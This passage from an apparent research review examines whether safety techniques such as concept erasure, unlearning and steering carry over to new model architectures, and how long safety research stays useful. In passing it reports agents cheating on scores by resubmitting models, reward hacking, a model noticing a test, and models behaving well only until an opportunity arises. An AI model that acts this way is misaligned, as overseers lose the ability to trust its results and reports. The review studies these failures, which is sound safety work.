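The tally below covers the ports described so far. Each case is one method moved from one design to another, so ESD on Flux and ESD on Stable Diffusion 3.5 count as one case. A method that runs but ruins the model's other output counts as having no working version. For unlearning, only results on WMDP count, since all the groups used that test. "Disputed" means that groups got different results.

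| Technique | Change of architecture | Outcome | What carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure: HiRM | U-Net → dual-stream | Unchanged | Artefact |
| Erasure: ESD, UCE, Concept Ablation | U-Net → dual-stream | Re-implementation | Objective and procedure |
| Erasure: Diff-Q, Receler, STEREO | U-Net → dual-stream | No working version | Nothing usable |
| Erasure: ESD, Concept Ablation, MACE | U-Net → single-stream | New mechanism | Objective |
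| Erasure: UCE | U-Net → single-stream | No working version | Nothing usable |
| Erasure: EraseAnything | Dual-stream → single-stream | New mechanism | Objective |
| Erasure: EraseAnything | Image → video transformer | Re-implementation | Objective and procedure |
| Unlearning: gradient ascent, NPO | Dense → MoE | New mechanism | Objective |
| Unlearning: gradient difference, RMU | Dense → MoE | Disputed | Objective, perhaps procedure |
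| Steering: fresh vectors | Dense → MoE | Unchanged | Objective and procedure |
| Steering: fresh vectors | Transformer → recurrent, hybrid, masked diffusion (three cases) | Re-implementation | Objective and procedure |
| Probing: tuned lens, probes for hidden answers | Transformer → recurrent | Re-implementation | Objective and procedure |
| Old steering vectors and old probes | Transformer → recurrent, hybrid (four cases) | New mechanism (a fitted map) | Artefact |
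| Old steering vector | Masked diffusion → transformer | No working version | Nothing usable |
| Preference training: GRPO | Dense → MoE, language model → image generator, left-to-right → masked diffusion (three cases) | New mechanism | Objective |
| Preference training: DPO | Left-to-right → masked diffusion | New mechanism | Objective |
| Refusal training | Dense → MoE, left-to-right → masked diffusion (two cases) | New mechanism | Objective |

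The totals by technique are:

| Technique | Unchanged | Re-implementation | New mechanism | No working version | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept erasure | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Steering and probing | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Preference and refusal training | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

An overall percentage would mean little, because the cases are not a random sample and small changes in the counting rules change the totals. For example, ESD, UCE and Concept Ablation count as re-implemented on dual-stream models, though all three erase nudity poorly there. A stricter rule would move them to "no working version", raising that category from four erasure cases to seven. Unlearning would look much better if celebrities counted as a target, since three of the four methods removed them from DeepSeek-V2-Lite without modification. The count excludes MACE on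 Flux because its only results come from a table whose other rows are too similar to published figures for a different model.

The cases also aren't independent. Grebe and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues supply ten of the 13 erasure cases. The nudity test that Jiang and colleagues ran on Z-Image includes another four older methods, such as EAP and Meta-Unlearning. Adding those would double the number of erasure methods that needed a new mechanism, based on results from the same group.

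### The dispute over RMU

Zhuang and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both found that plain RMU reduced an MoE model's MMLU score to about 0.35. A test from October 2026 found almost no damage. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tuned nine unlearning methods on three recent MoE models. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after RMU, which they applied separately for biology and cybersecurity:

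| Model | Biology questions | MMLU | Cybersecurity questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 83.2 → 44.1 | 82.4 → 82.4 | 57.6 → 27.5 | 82.4 → 81.8 |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4 → 37.4 | 85.0 → 84.3 | 58.9 → 35.7 | 85.0 → 84.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 78.9 → 29.2 | 74.3 → 70.0 | 50.8 → 26.8 | 74.3 → 72.6 |

In mixture-of-experts models with 128 or 256 experts per layer, RMU removed between 67% and 93% of the above-chance score on the hazardous questions and lowered MMLU scores by at most 4.3 points, with no special treatment of the router. This result is also evidence against the guess that more experts make unlearning harder.

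Tuning is a plausible explanation for the disagreement. Jin and colleagues let RMU change only three layers and set the retain term's weight to 634 for Qwen3.5 and 4.45 for Gemma 4. An engineer who copied one model's setting to the other would be off by a factor of about 140 and could easily blame the router for the result. But Jin and colleagues also used different models from the older studies and tested no dense model, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

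NPO also did less damage in their experiments, lowering MMLU scores by at most 6.3 points. They set its $\beta$ to 0.1, where Zhuang and colleagues had used 0.001. At best, it removed only about half of the hazardous knowledge. Gradient ascent failed in all six settings, but this is little evidence about architecture because it works badly on dense models as well.

Whether a technique counts as a failure can depend on the choice of test alone. After gradient difference removed cybersecurity knowledge from Qwen3.5, the model still scored 78.6% on MMLU, but its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 85.8% to zero. On MMLU alone, the technique would have counted as a success. Jin and colleagues chose the training checkpoint with the largest gap between its scores on MMLU and on the hazardous questions, without considering mathematics, so a different checkpoint might have done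 better.

### Incentives and tuning

Most of the "new mechanism" verdicts come from researchers who were proposing the new mechanism. There is little reason to publish a redesign if the old method works, so they gain from finding that it doesn't. This incentive affects what they look for and how hard they try to make the older methods work, though it isn't evidence of bad faith.

It can also affect how they describe earlier work. Zhu and colleagues write that existing unlearning methods had been developed and validated only on dense models, although Li and colleagues had already released a Mixtral model with RMU applied. Zhu and colleagues also took their dense reference scores from the original papers instead of rerunning the methods.

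Grebe and colleagues document their tuning unusually well, so their results show how much it matters. For nudity on Flux, they report 20 combinations of settings for their own method, GEM, which left between 4.7% and 16.5% of pictures on the I2P prompts unsafe. For ESD, they varied only the number of training steps from one target to another, and 17.6% of pictures were unsafe. GEM's worst setting was hardly better than ESD. A wider search might not have helped ESD, but without one we can't tell whether the method is weak or was poorly tuned.

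Not all of their changes handicapped the older methods. For Concept Ablation, they dropped the original's memory-saving approximation and kept a full copy of the unedited model as the reference. But they ran UCE without its list of concepts to preserve, to keep the set-up the same across targets.

### Cases that go missing

Grebe and colleagues chose baselines that had public code and could run on the newer image generators. They left out Receler and STEREO because "these methods or their existing implementations were not functional" on Flux or Stable Diffusion 3.5. It is unclear from this wording whether the methods themselves fail on these models or only their code does, which matters a great deal for a failure rate. The tally counts both methods as having no working version, but a few weeks of engineering might change that.

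Their absence also distorts the comparison on Flux, because Receler is among the most robust methods for the older models. It trains against adversarial prompts, which attackers design to bring an erased concept back. Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ten everyday object classes, such as "airplane". The table shows how often the erased object still appeared:

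| Method | Ordinary prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 95.0% |
| ESD | 26.5% | 66.7% |
| UCE | 18.5% | 36.9% |
| Receler | 15.0% | 14.8% |

The Flux comparison includes ESD and UCE but not Receler, the best of the three. A reader who saw only the Flux results would underestimate how well the older methods worked on the models they were built for.

Grebe and colleagues at least mention the methods they dropped, in an appendix. Other researchers may try a port, fail and publish nothing, and many methods have never been tried on a new architecture. The published cases therefore miss some failures, but they also miss successes. A text classifier or a filtered dataset usually works with a new architecture straight away, and nobody writes a paper about it. Companies that move a safeguard to a new model rarely disclose whether the architecture changed. There is no way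 to tell from the published cases whether they overstate or understate how often techniques fail.

A count of ports also leaves out methods that only the new architecture makes possible. Jin and colleagues' own method, REX, works by adding and then deleting experts, which a dense model doesn't have. It adds eight experts to every layer of an MoE model, copied from the experts that activate unusually often on hazardous text. Further training routes hazardous text to the new experts and ordinary text to the old ones. The developer then deletes the new experts and applies a light version of RMU to what remains. On Qwen3.5, accuracy on the biology questions is 80.8% with the extra experts and 32.4% without them, while MMLU falls from 80.1% to 77.2%.

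REX also seems to last longer than RMU. After the same fine-tuning on 250 million tokens, accuracy on the biology questions rose to 42.8% with REX and 78.3% with RMU. But Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the REX model with the extra experts still attached and deleted them afterwards. Outsiders who download the public version wouldn't have those experts, so this comparison doesn't show how well REX resists their fine-tuning.

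### Old models in new tests

Many new studies don't test whether a technique carries over to a new architecture, because they use only old models. Weng and colleagues published their benchmark in December 2025 and used Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the base model, although it dates from August 2022 and Flux had been out since August 2024. They also propose a defence that uses cross-attention maps to find the unwanted object and then replaces that part of the picture with noise. The newer generators lack the cross-attention component that this defence depends on.

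An earlier benchmark by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, has the same focus. It compared 13 methods for removing nudity, violence and horror. Seven of the 11 entries in its classification train the U-Net. The team also used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate the images that human annotators labelled, and used those labels to help choose their automatic detectors.

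Similarly, Xie and colleagues note that most unlearning benchmarks were designed for dense models and tested on them. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) still used Zephyr-7B, released in October 2023, as one of its test models. No survey seems to track how quickly researchers moved away from Zephyr-7B. In steering research, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists replication across architectures as future work.

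Researchers have good reasons to keep using old models, since results on Stable Diffusion 1.4 can be compared with dozens of earlier papers and small models take little compute to train. But as a result, the published evidence is concentrated on the models least relevant to current use.

### How long the first test takes

When researchers do turn to a new design, the first safety test can come quickly. The table shows the time from a well-known model's release to the earliest known public work that adapted a safety method to that model or tested one on it.

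| Model and design | Release | First safety method | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B (MoE) | December 2023 | RMU | 2024 | About a year at most |
| Mamba (recurrent) | December 2023 | Steering and probing by Paulo and colleagues | April 2024 | 4 months |
| Flux.1 (mostly known as dual-stream) | August 2024 | EraseAnything | December 2024 | 4 months |
| Z-Image (single-stream) | November 2025 | Z-Erase | March 2026 | 4 months |

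These lags would be shorter if an earlier test was overlooked, but they could be much longer if measured from a different starting point. Shazeer and colleagues described MoE layers for language models in 2017, about seven years before anyone applied RMU to Mixtral. Stable Diffusion 3 used dual-stream blocks before Flux did, and HunyuanImage 3.0, another single-stream generator, appeared about two months before Z-Image.

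An average over the table's four rows would make safety research look faster than it is, because the first test of a technique may not succeed. Paulo and colleagues could hardly change refusal in recurrent models in 2024, and Bosco and Srinivasan reported large effects only in 2026, more than two years after Mamba's release. The table also leaves out every design that has not yet been tested, such as the altered residual stream in Kimi K3.

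### A study that would give a real rate

To estimate how often techniques fail, researchers need a sample that wasn't chosen for its results. They could list every erasure, unlearning and steering method from a fixed period, including those without working code, and sample from it at random. They would publish the list and the criteria for success before testing any methods. If half of 40 sampled methods failed, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 35% to 65%. Narrowing it to between 40% and 60% would take about 100 methods.

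They would then repeat each method's original result on its original architecture, because otherwise a method that never worked would look like one that failed to transfer. *When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (2026), a study outside AI safety, follows this order. It first replicates an earlier study exactly, then tests other model families. The earlier study relied on versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI planned to shut down in 2026, which is a good reason to use open models. The replication doesn't try to isolate the effect of architecture, which a study of portability would have to do.

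Attributing a technique's failure to a change of architecture requires a control, a second model with the old architecture, because methods also lose strength between models of the same design. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), researchers trained steering vectors to improve reasoning and moved them between versions of the same Qwen2.5 model. In one group, vectors from the instruction-tuned and mathematics versions gave the base version only 38% and 32% of the gain it got from its own vectors. These versions had the same width and depth, so a similar loss on a new architecture would not show that the architecture caused it.

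If $E$ is the effect of a method, such as the share of unsafe pictures it removes, the loss due to architecture is roughly

$$L = \frac{E_{control} - E_{new}}{E_{old}} .$$

Suppose a method removes 80% of unsafe pictures on the original model, 76% on the control and 40% on the new architecture. The method loses 50% of its original effect on the new architecture and 5% on the control, so $L$ is 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45. The formula works only if the new model and the control are a matched pair.

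Each method would also need to be tested on several target behaviours. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) reports that how well steering works depends mostly on the dataset for the behaviour and much less on the model. Testing only one behaviour could therefore suggest an architectural failure when the behaviour was just unusually hard, or miss a failure because the behaviour was easy.

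Engineers with no stake in any of the methods would port them, using the same number of tuning runs on each model. They would first run the existing code unchanged, then spend a fixed time, perhaps two weeks, re-implementing the method from the paper and the code. They would ask the original developers for help or try a new mechanism only if that failed. Recording the stage at which each method began to work would make the four outcomes measurable and show whether a failure came from the code or from the underlying idea.

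Starting with concept erasure would take the fewest resources. Grebe and colleagues needed about half an hour on one A100 processor to train ESD to erase nudity from Flux. At that speed, 100 methods with 20 settings each would take about 1,000 processor-hours per model, plus the time to generate and check the pictures. Re-implementing the methods would take far longer, because at up to two weeks each, all 100 could take one engineer almost four years.

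## Arguments about how long safety research stays useful

How long a safety technique stays useful depends partly on how often architectures change and how quickly researchers adapt, so even an accurate failure rate would not be enough to estimate it. A pessimistic argument has three premises: safety techniques depend on particular features of a model, those features change, and adapting a technique to the new features takes longer than is safe. If all three hold, much of today's safety work will stop being useful before the most dangerous systems arrive.

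### Where the premises are weakest

The first premise holds for only some parts of a technique. ESD's edits to cross-attention could not be applied to Z-Image, which has no cross-attention layers, but its objective carried over. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected more generally in 2016 that the alignment proposals of the time depended only weakly on details such as architecture and optimisation method.

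Christiano also put a limit on how much not knowing the future design slows research. Suppose the right approach differs completely from one design to another, and the most likely design has probability $p$. A researcher who bets on that design does on average $p$ times as much useful work as one who knows which design will be used. Knowing in advance therefore speeds up the work by a factor of at most $1/p$, or 2.5 if $p$ is 0.4. This is an average, and when $p$ is 0.4 there is a 60% chance that the researcher's work is useless.

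History supports the second premise. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), lists the steps that led to current language models: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, RLHF and chatbots in 2022, and written reasoning in 2024. But most of these steps added to the earlier ones without replacing them.

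Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), assumes that the current paradigm will continue for the foreseeable future, because developers have already invested money and expertise in it, continued progress gives them little reason to fund alternatives, and no alternative looks as promising. But the plan defines the paradigm broadly as more computation and data, learning and search, and better algorithms. The moves from U-Nets to single-stream transformers and from dense models to mixture-of-experts models both fit that definition, so the paradigm can continue even if a new architecture lacks the feature that a particular safety technique needs.

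Whether the third premise holds depends on what happens while a safety technique is being adapted. A ten-month adaptation does little harm if the developer delays the release or if other safeguards are enough in the meantime, but even one month may be too long if the developer publishes the weights immediately.

### How much of an architecture's life a technique covers

Suppose an architecture is in use for $T$ months and adapting a technique to it takes $L$ months. If $L$ is less than $T$, the technique is available for a share

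$$A = \frac{T - L}{T}$$

of that time. If $L$ is longer than $T$, the technique is never available. The values in the table are illustrative.

| Case | T | L | Technique available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow adaptation | 24 months | 10 months | 58% |
| Fast adaptation | 24 months | 4 months | 83% |
| Slow adaptation, AI doubles the speed of both | 12 months | 5 months | 58% |
| Slow adaptation, AI doubles only the speed of architecture change | 12 months | 10 months | 17% |

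Only the ratio of $L$ to $T$ matters, so faster safety research doesn't help if architectures change faster by the same factor. DeepMind's plan predicts that the two will speed up roughly together in the near term, because capabilities and safety research share tasks such as implementing experiments and creating datasets. The four-month figure is optimistic, because it matches the time to the first published adaptation for several well-known models, and a first adaptation may not work well.

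The formula leaves out the overlap between generations. If half of all use stays on the old, protected model during the ten months of adaptation, only five months' worth of use is unprotected, and coverage rises from 58% to 79%. The formula also treats protection as all or nothing. If the unadapted technique gives 30% protection on the new architecture and the adapted one gives 90%, average protection over the 24 months is 65%.

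A developer can also start adapting safety techniques to a new architecture before release. If the work takes ten months, starting six months early leaves a four-month gap after release, which raises coverage as much as finishing the work in four months would. Outside researchers usually can't start early, because they learn the design only when the developer publishes it.

Other omissions make the formula's estimate too optimistic. Some techniques never get a version that works on the new architecture. Copies of an open model downloaded in the first month stay unprotected even after the technique becomes available. And an average over months is a poor measure of risk when a single failure could cause severe harm.

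### The case that successors will resemble present systems

Christiano used the term "prosaic AGI" for artificial general intelligence built without any fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. He thought its probability was above 10% and argued that it should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. He argued that researchers could start immediately, and that even if powerful AI took another form, aligning it would probably have much in common with aligning prosaic AGI.

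He also gave extra weight to early arrival, guessing that an hour of alignment work matters perhaps ten times as much if AI arrives within 15 years, and in that case it is more likely to be prosaic. If early arrival has a 20% chance, and AI would be prosaic in half of the early cases and a tenth of the late ones, the overall chance of prosaic AI is 18%. With the tenfold weight on early cases, prosaic cases make up 39% of the weighted total.

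The evidence since 2016 favours Christiano's view that the paradigm would last, since the leading systems are still neural networks that learn from large amounts of data. But this guarantees little for techniques that depend on architectural details, because the transformer didn't exist when he wrote. The preference training that he and his colleagues tested in 2017 outlasted the small networks they used because it needed only a model's outputs and comparisons between them.

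A more recent defence applies even if the successor isn't a language model. In *Could LLM alignment research reduce x-risk*, Hua considers successors that are at least as powerful as current language models but not wildly superhuman, and that developers can still train to do specific things. He expects behavioural tests to run on them unmodified. Researchers, or more likely their AI coding assistants, could also repeat old experiments on the new system, for example by training it in an environment where it can earn reward by cheating and observing what else changes.

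Hua expects interpretability to transfer partly. A general system needs only a little of its knowledge for any one task, so methods that break its activity into a few active components should still find such components. He has no comparable reason to expect steering to transfer, although the tests on Mamba and RWKV give some evidence that it does, at least between neural networks with a residual stream. Work on written reasoning would transfer poorly to a system that doesn't reason in writing.

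The main weakness, which Hua acknowledges, is that a test can run on a new architecture without measuring the same thing. A questionnaire that reliably detects sycophancy in language models might predict nothing about another kind of system. Similarly, some unlearning methods ran on MoE models but damaged them.

### The case for a different paradigm

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks language models will never become superintelligent. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he expects superintelligence to come from "brain-like AGI", which would learn by methods similar to the brain's. He estimates that more than 95% of people in AI alignment, safety and governance instead see language models as on a continuous path to superintelligence.

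Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as a fairly uniform learning algorithm that nobody yet understands. Humans later invented farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design that evolved on the savannah. This is a good reason to think that another powerful learning algorithm exists, but it doesn't show that developers will find it before language models become dangerous. Byrnes believes language models can't become dangerous in this way, but he declines to argue for that view in the essay.

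Byrnes answers the objection that someone would already have found such an algorithm by arguing that simple ideas can take a long time to find. For example, researchers were confused about causal inference for decades before Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework. He expects language models to help with the search only as ordinary research tools, although the agents in the experiments described below already propose and test methods on their own.

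Byrnes estimates that progress from a seemingly irrelevant system to superintelligence would take at most about two years, and perhaps no time at all. Two years would be enough to adapt safety techniques if that took ten months, but if the whole advance happened in one training run, even a one-month adaptation would come too late. He therefore wants researchers to prepare while the new paradigm still looks unimportant.

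*Foom & Doom 2* (2025) explains why lessons from language models might mislead. It attributes about 99% of a language model's competent behaviour to imitation of human text. In a partly invented example, a model writes a difficult proof correctly with probability $10^{-50}$ before training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after RLHF and 30% after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining supplies 95% of that improvement, somewhat less than the paper's 99%.

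On this view, RLHF only selects among behaviours that the model has already learned from people. A brain-like system would not have learned these behaviours, so reward would have to build them from scratch. RLHF also penalises a model for moving away from its starting point, which helps when the model already writes like a reasonable person. The same penalty could be applied to a system that starts with random behaviour, but it would preserve nothing useful.

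Byrnes's argument challenges even the technique whose objective has survived every architecture change so far. The published tests can't settle whether he is right, because he expects a much larger shift than the one from recurrent networks to transformers, so successful steering in Mamba is weak evidence against him. For the same reason, his argument gives little reason to expect safety techniques to fail when a developer adds experts or linear attention to an ordinary language model.

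Another essay, *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, distinguishes the AIs that current training produces from powerful agents that model the world and act in it as people do. It argues that applying findings about current AIs to such agents assumes a strong claim about how intelligence works, for which there is little evidence.

DeepMind's plan concedes that if a new paradigm displaces the current one, many of the planned measures would no longer be appropriate and the company would have to rethink its approach. Until then, the company prefers to defer some distant risks, because researchers can design protections much more easily once they know how a capability will arise. DeepMind and Byrnes therefore disagree largely about how much warning there will be.

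### Methods that assume little about the network

A third group of researchers avoids relying on a particular design. In a comment on Hua's post, one researcher says their team assumed only learning and search, not language models. Many alignment methods need only those two assumptions. Much of the work on AI control, which tries to limit the damage a misaligned system can do, assumes only that the AI is a program running on a computer.

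This favours work on data, objectives, behavioural tests and outside safeguards, such as filters, separate classifiers and restrictions on the tools an AI can use. But these methods also rest on assumptions. DeepMind's approach to misuse, for example, assumes that dangerous capabilities will appear in leading models from a few central developers. If those capabilities instead came from combining many easily reproduced components, an attacker could rebuild a protected component without its safeguards.

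Methods that test only a model's behaviour may also miss problems that access to its internals would reveal. Byrnes points out that lasting good behaviour looks the same as good behaviour that will end when an opportunity arises. Suppose that 60% of a model's possible behaviour is reliably good, 10% is good only until such an opportunity, and 30% is openly bad. Training that removes all the openly bad behaviour raises the first two shares to about 86% and 14%. The model then looks perfect, but the ratio between those shares is still six to one.

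Access to a model's internals can sometimes help, as it did when activations revealed that Mythos 5 had noticed a test. Much of the work behind an internal method such as a probe can also be reused, because engineers can fit a new probe to the same labelled conversations. DeepMind's plan includes interpretability alongside monitoring and computer security.

### Whether AI agents make adaptation cheap

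If AI agents can do the adaptation, $L$ could fall from months to days. The best evidence so far is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Teams of five agents, all based on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce one failure at a time in an open model with two to seven billion parameters. The ten failures included deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks.

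Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor and received a score. It could repeat this for up to 48 hours. For each test, the score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}} .$$

The agents tried to raise a model's score, which is the geometric mean of its improvements on three to five tests. A model that goes from 0.40 to 0.70 on one test and from 0.60 to 0.68 on another closes 50% and 20% of the gaps to 1.0, for a geometric mean of 32%. If the model doesn't improve on one test, its score is zero.

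The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in how people measure success. These methods also improved results on a test the agents never saw. For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers. The agents beat the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. However, the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

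An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the processors that train the model. At that price, a developer could afford to search for new methods on every new model.

Chen and colleagues applied the selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the improvements persisted. In four of the ten cases, the larger model also came from a different family (Olmo to Phi twice, Llama to Phi once and Phi to Olmo once). A training recipe that agents find on one developer's model can therefore work when it is used to train another developer's model. But this was a test of scale, in which size, data and developer changed together, so it doesn't show that agents can port a technique from, say, a dense model to a mixture-of-experts model.

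For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% used preference training. Methods like these were already among the easier ones to port because they work on text and outputs. The results are weaker evidence about repairing a method such as UCE, whose formula needs a fixed encoding for each word.

Agents also need a test that detects the failure. In Liang and colleagues' experiment with OLMoE, an agent that optimised only the ordinary jailbreak score would have accepted fine-tuning that depended largely on the new routing. The agent study's check on general ability was also coarse, because a method could lose roughly 11 points on a test and still pass. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

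People still have to build and check such tests, and Chen and colleagues note that benchmarks need adjusting for each model. Suppose a ten-month adaptation consists of six months of experiments and four months of designing tests. If agents make the experiments ten times faster, the adaptation time $L$ falls to 4.6 months and coverage rises from 58% to 81%. Even if the experiments took no time, coverage would rise only to 83%, because designing the tests would still take four months.

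In a test closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The early version had already received some alignment training. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements in any of their experiments last through extensive further reinforcement learning.

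Their earlier work supports the same conclusion. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, AI agents studied how to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. In 800 combined hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000, they closed 97% of the performance gap to a model trained on correct answers. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes human researchers as the bottleneck that such agents could relieve.

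Cheap agents may nevertheless speed up capabilities more than safety. Chen and colleagues warn that serious failures may appear only during tasks that last for days, which makes each experiment slow, while feedback on capabilities is easier to get. That would make the outcome in the last row of the availability table more likely. Agents can also cheat. They did so in 39 of 1,601 attempts in this study, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a lucky score. They didn't try hard to hide it, and agents that tried harder could be more difficult to catch.

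### How researchers choose what to work on

Researchers who agree that future models will differ still choose different work. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, thinks it is "mostly right" that safety research is worth much less today than it will be later, because current models are far less capable than the ones that cause concern. But in *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety work* (2025), he argues that the most capable models people can trust may stay about as capable as today's. Developers would then use them to monitor stronger, less trusted systems. Research on today's models would stay useful because those models, or similar ones, would still be in use.

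Byrnes doubts that such supervision would work in his scenario. If the stronger system has spent six months learning how to run a company, a weaker supervisor can't judge one of its decisions without learning most of the same things. He works instead on how to write a reward function that would make a brain-like system care about people, which he thinks researchers can work on now by studying brains.

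*My research agenda and work* describes a more targeted bet, which is to predict what the first AI capable of taking over will look like and study the alignment techniques its developers will probably use. DeepMind's plan prioritizes areas that already have empirical support or seem necessary for reducing risk. It also aims for an "anytime" approach that the company could put into practice whenever needed, even if dangerous AI arrives early.

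Hua was planning to work on aligning language models and wrote partly to check whether that work would still be useful if the most dangerous systems turned out not to be language models. He concluded that much of it would be. He left open whether more people should do this work, because that depends on what else they could do with their time.
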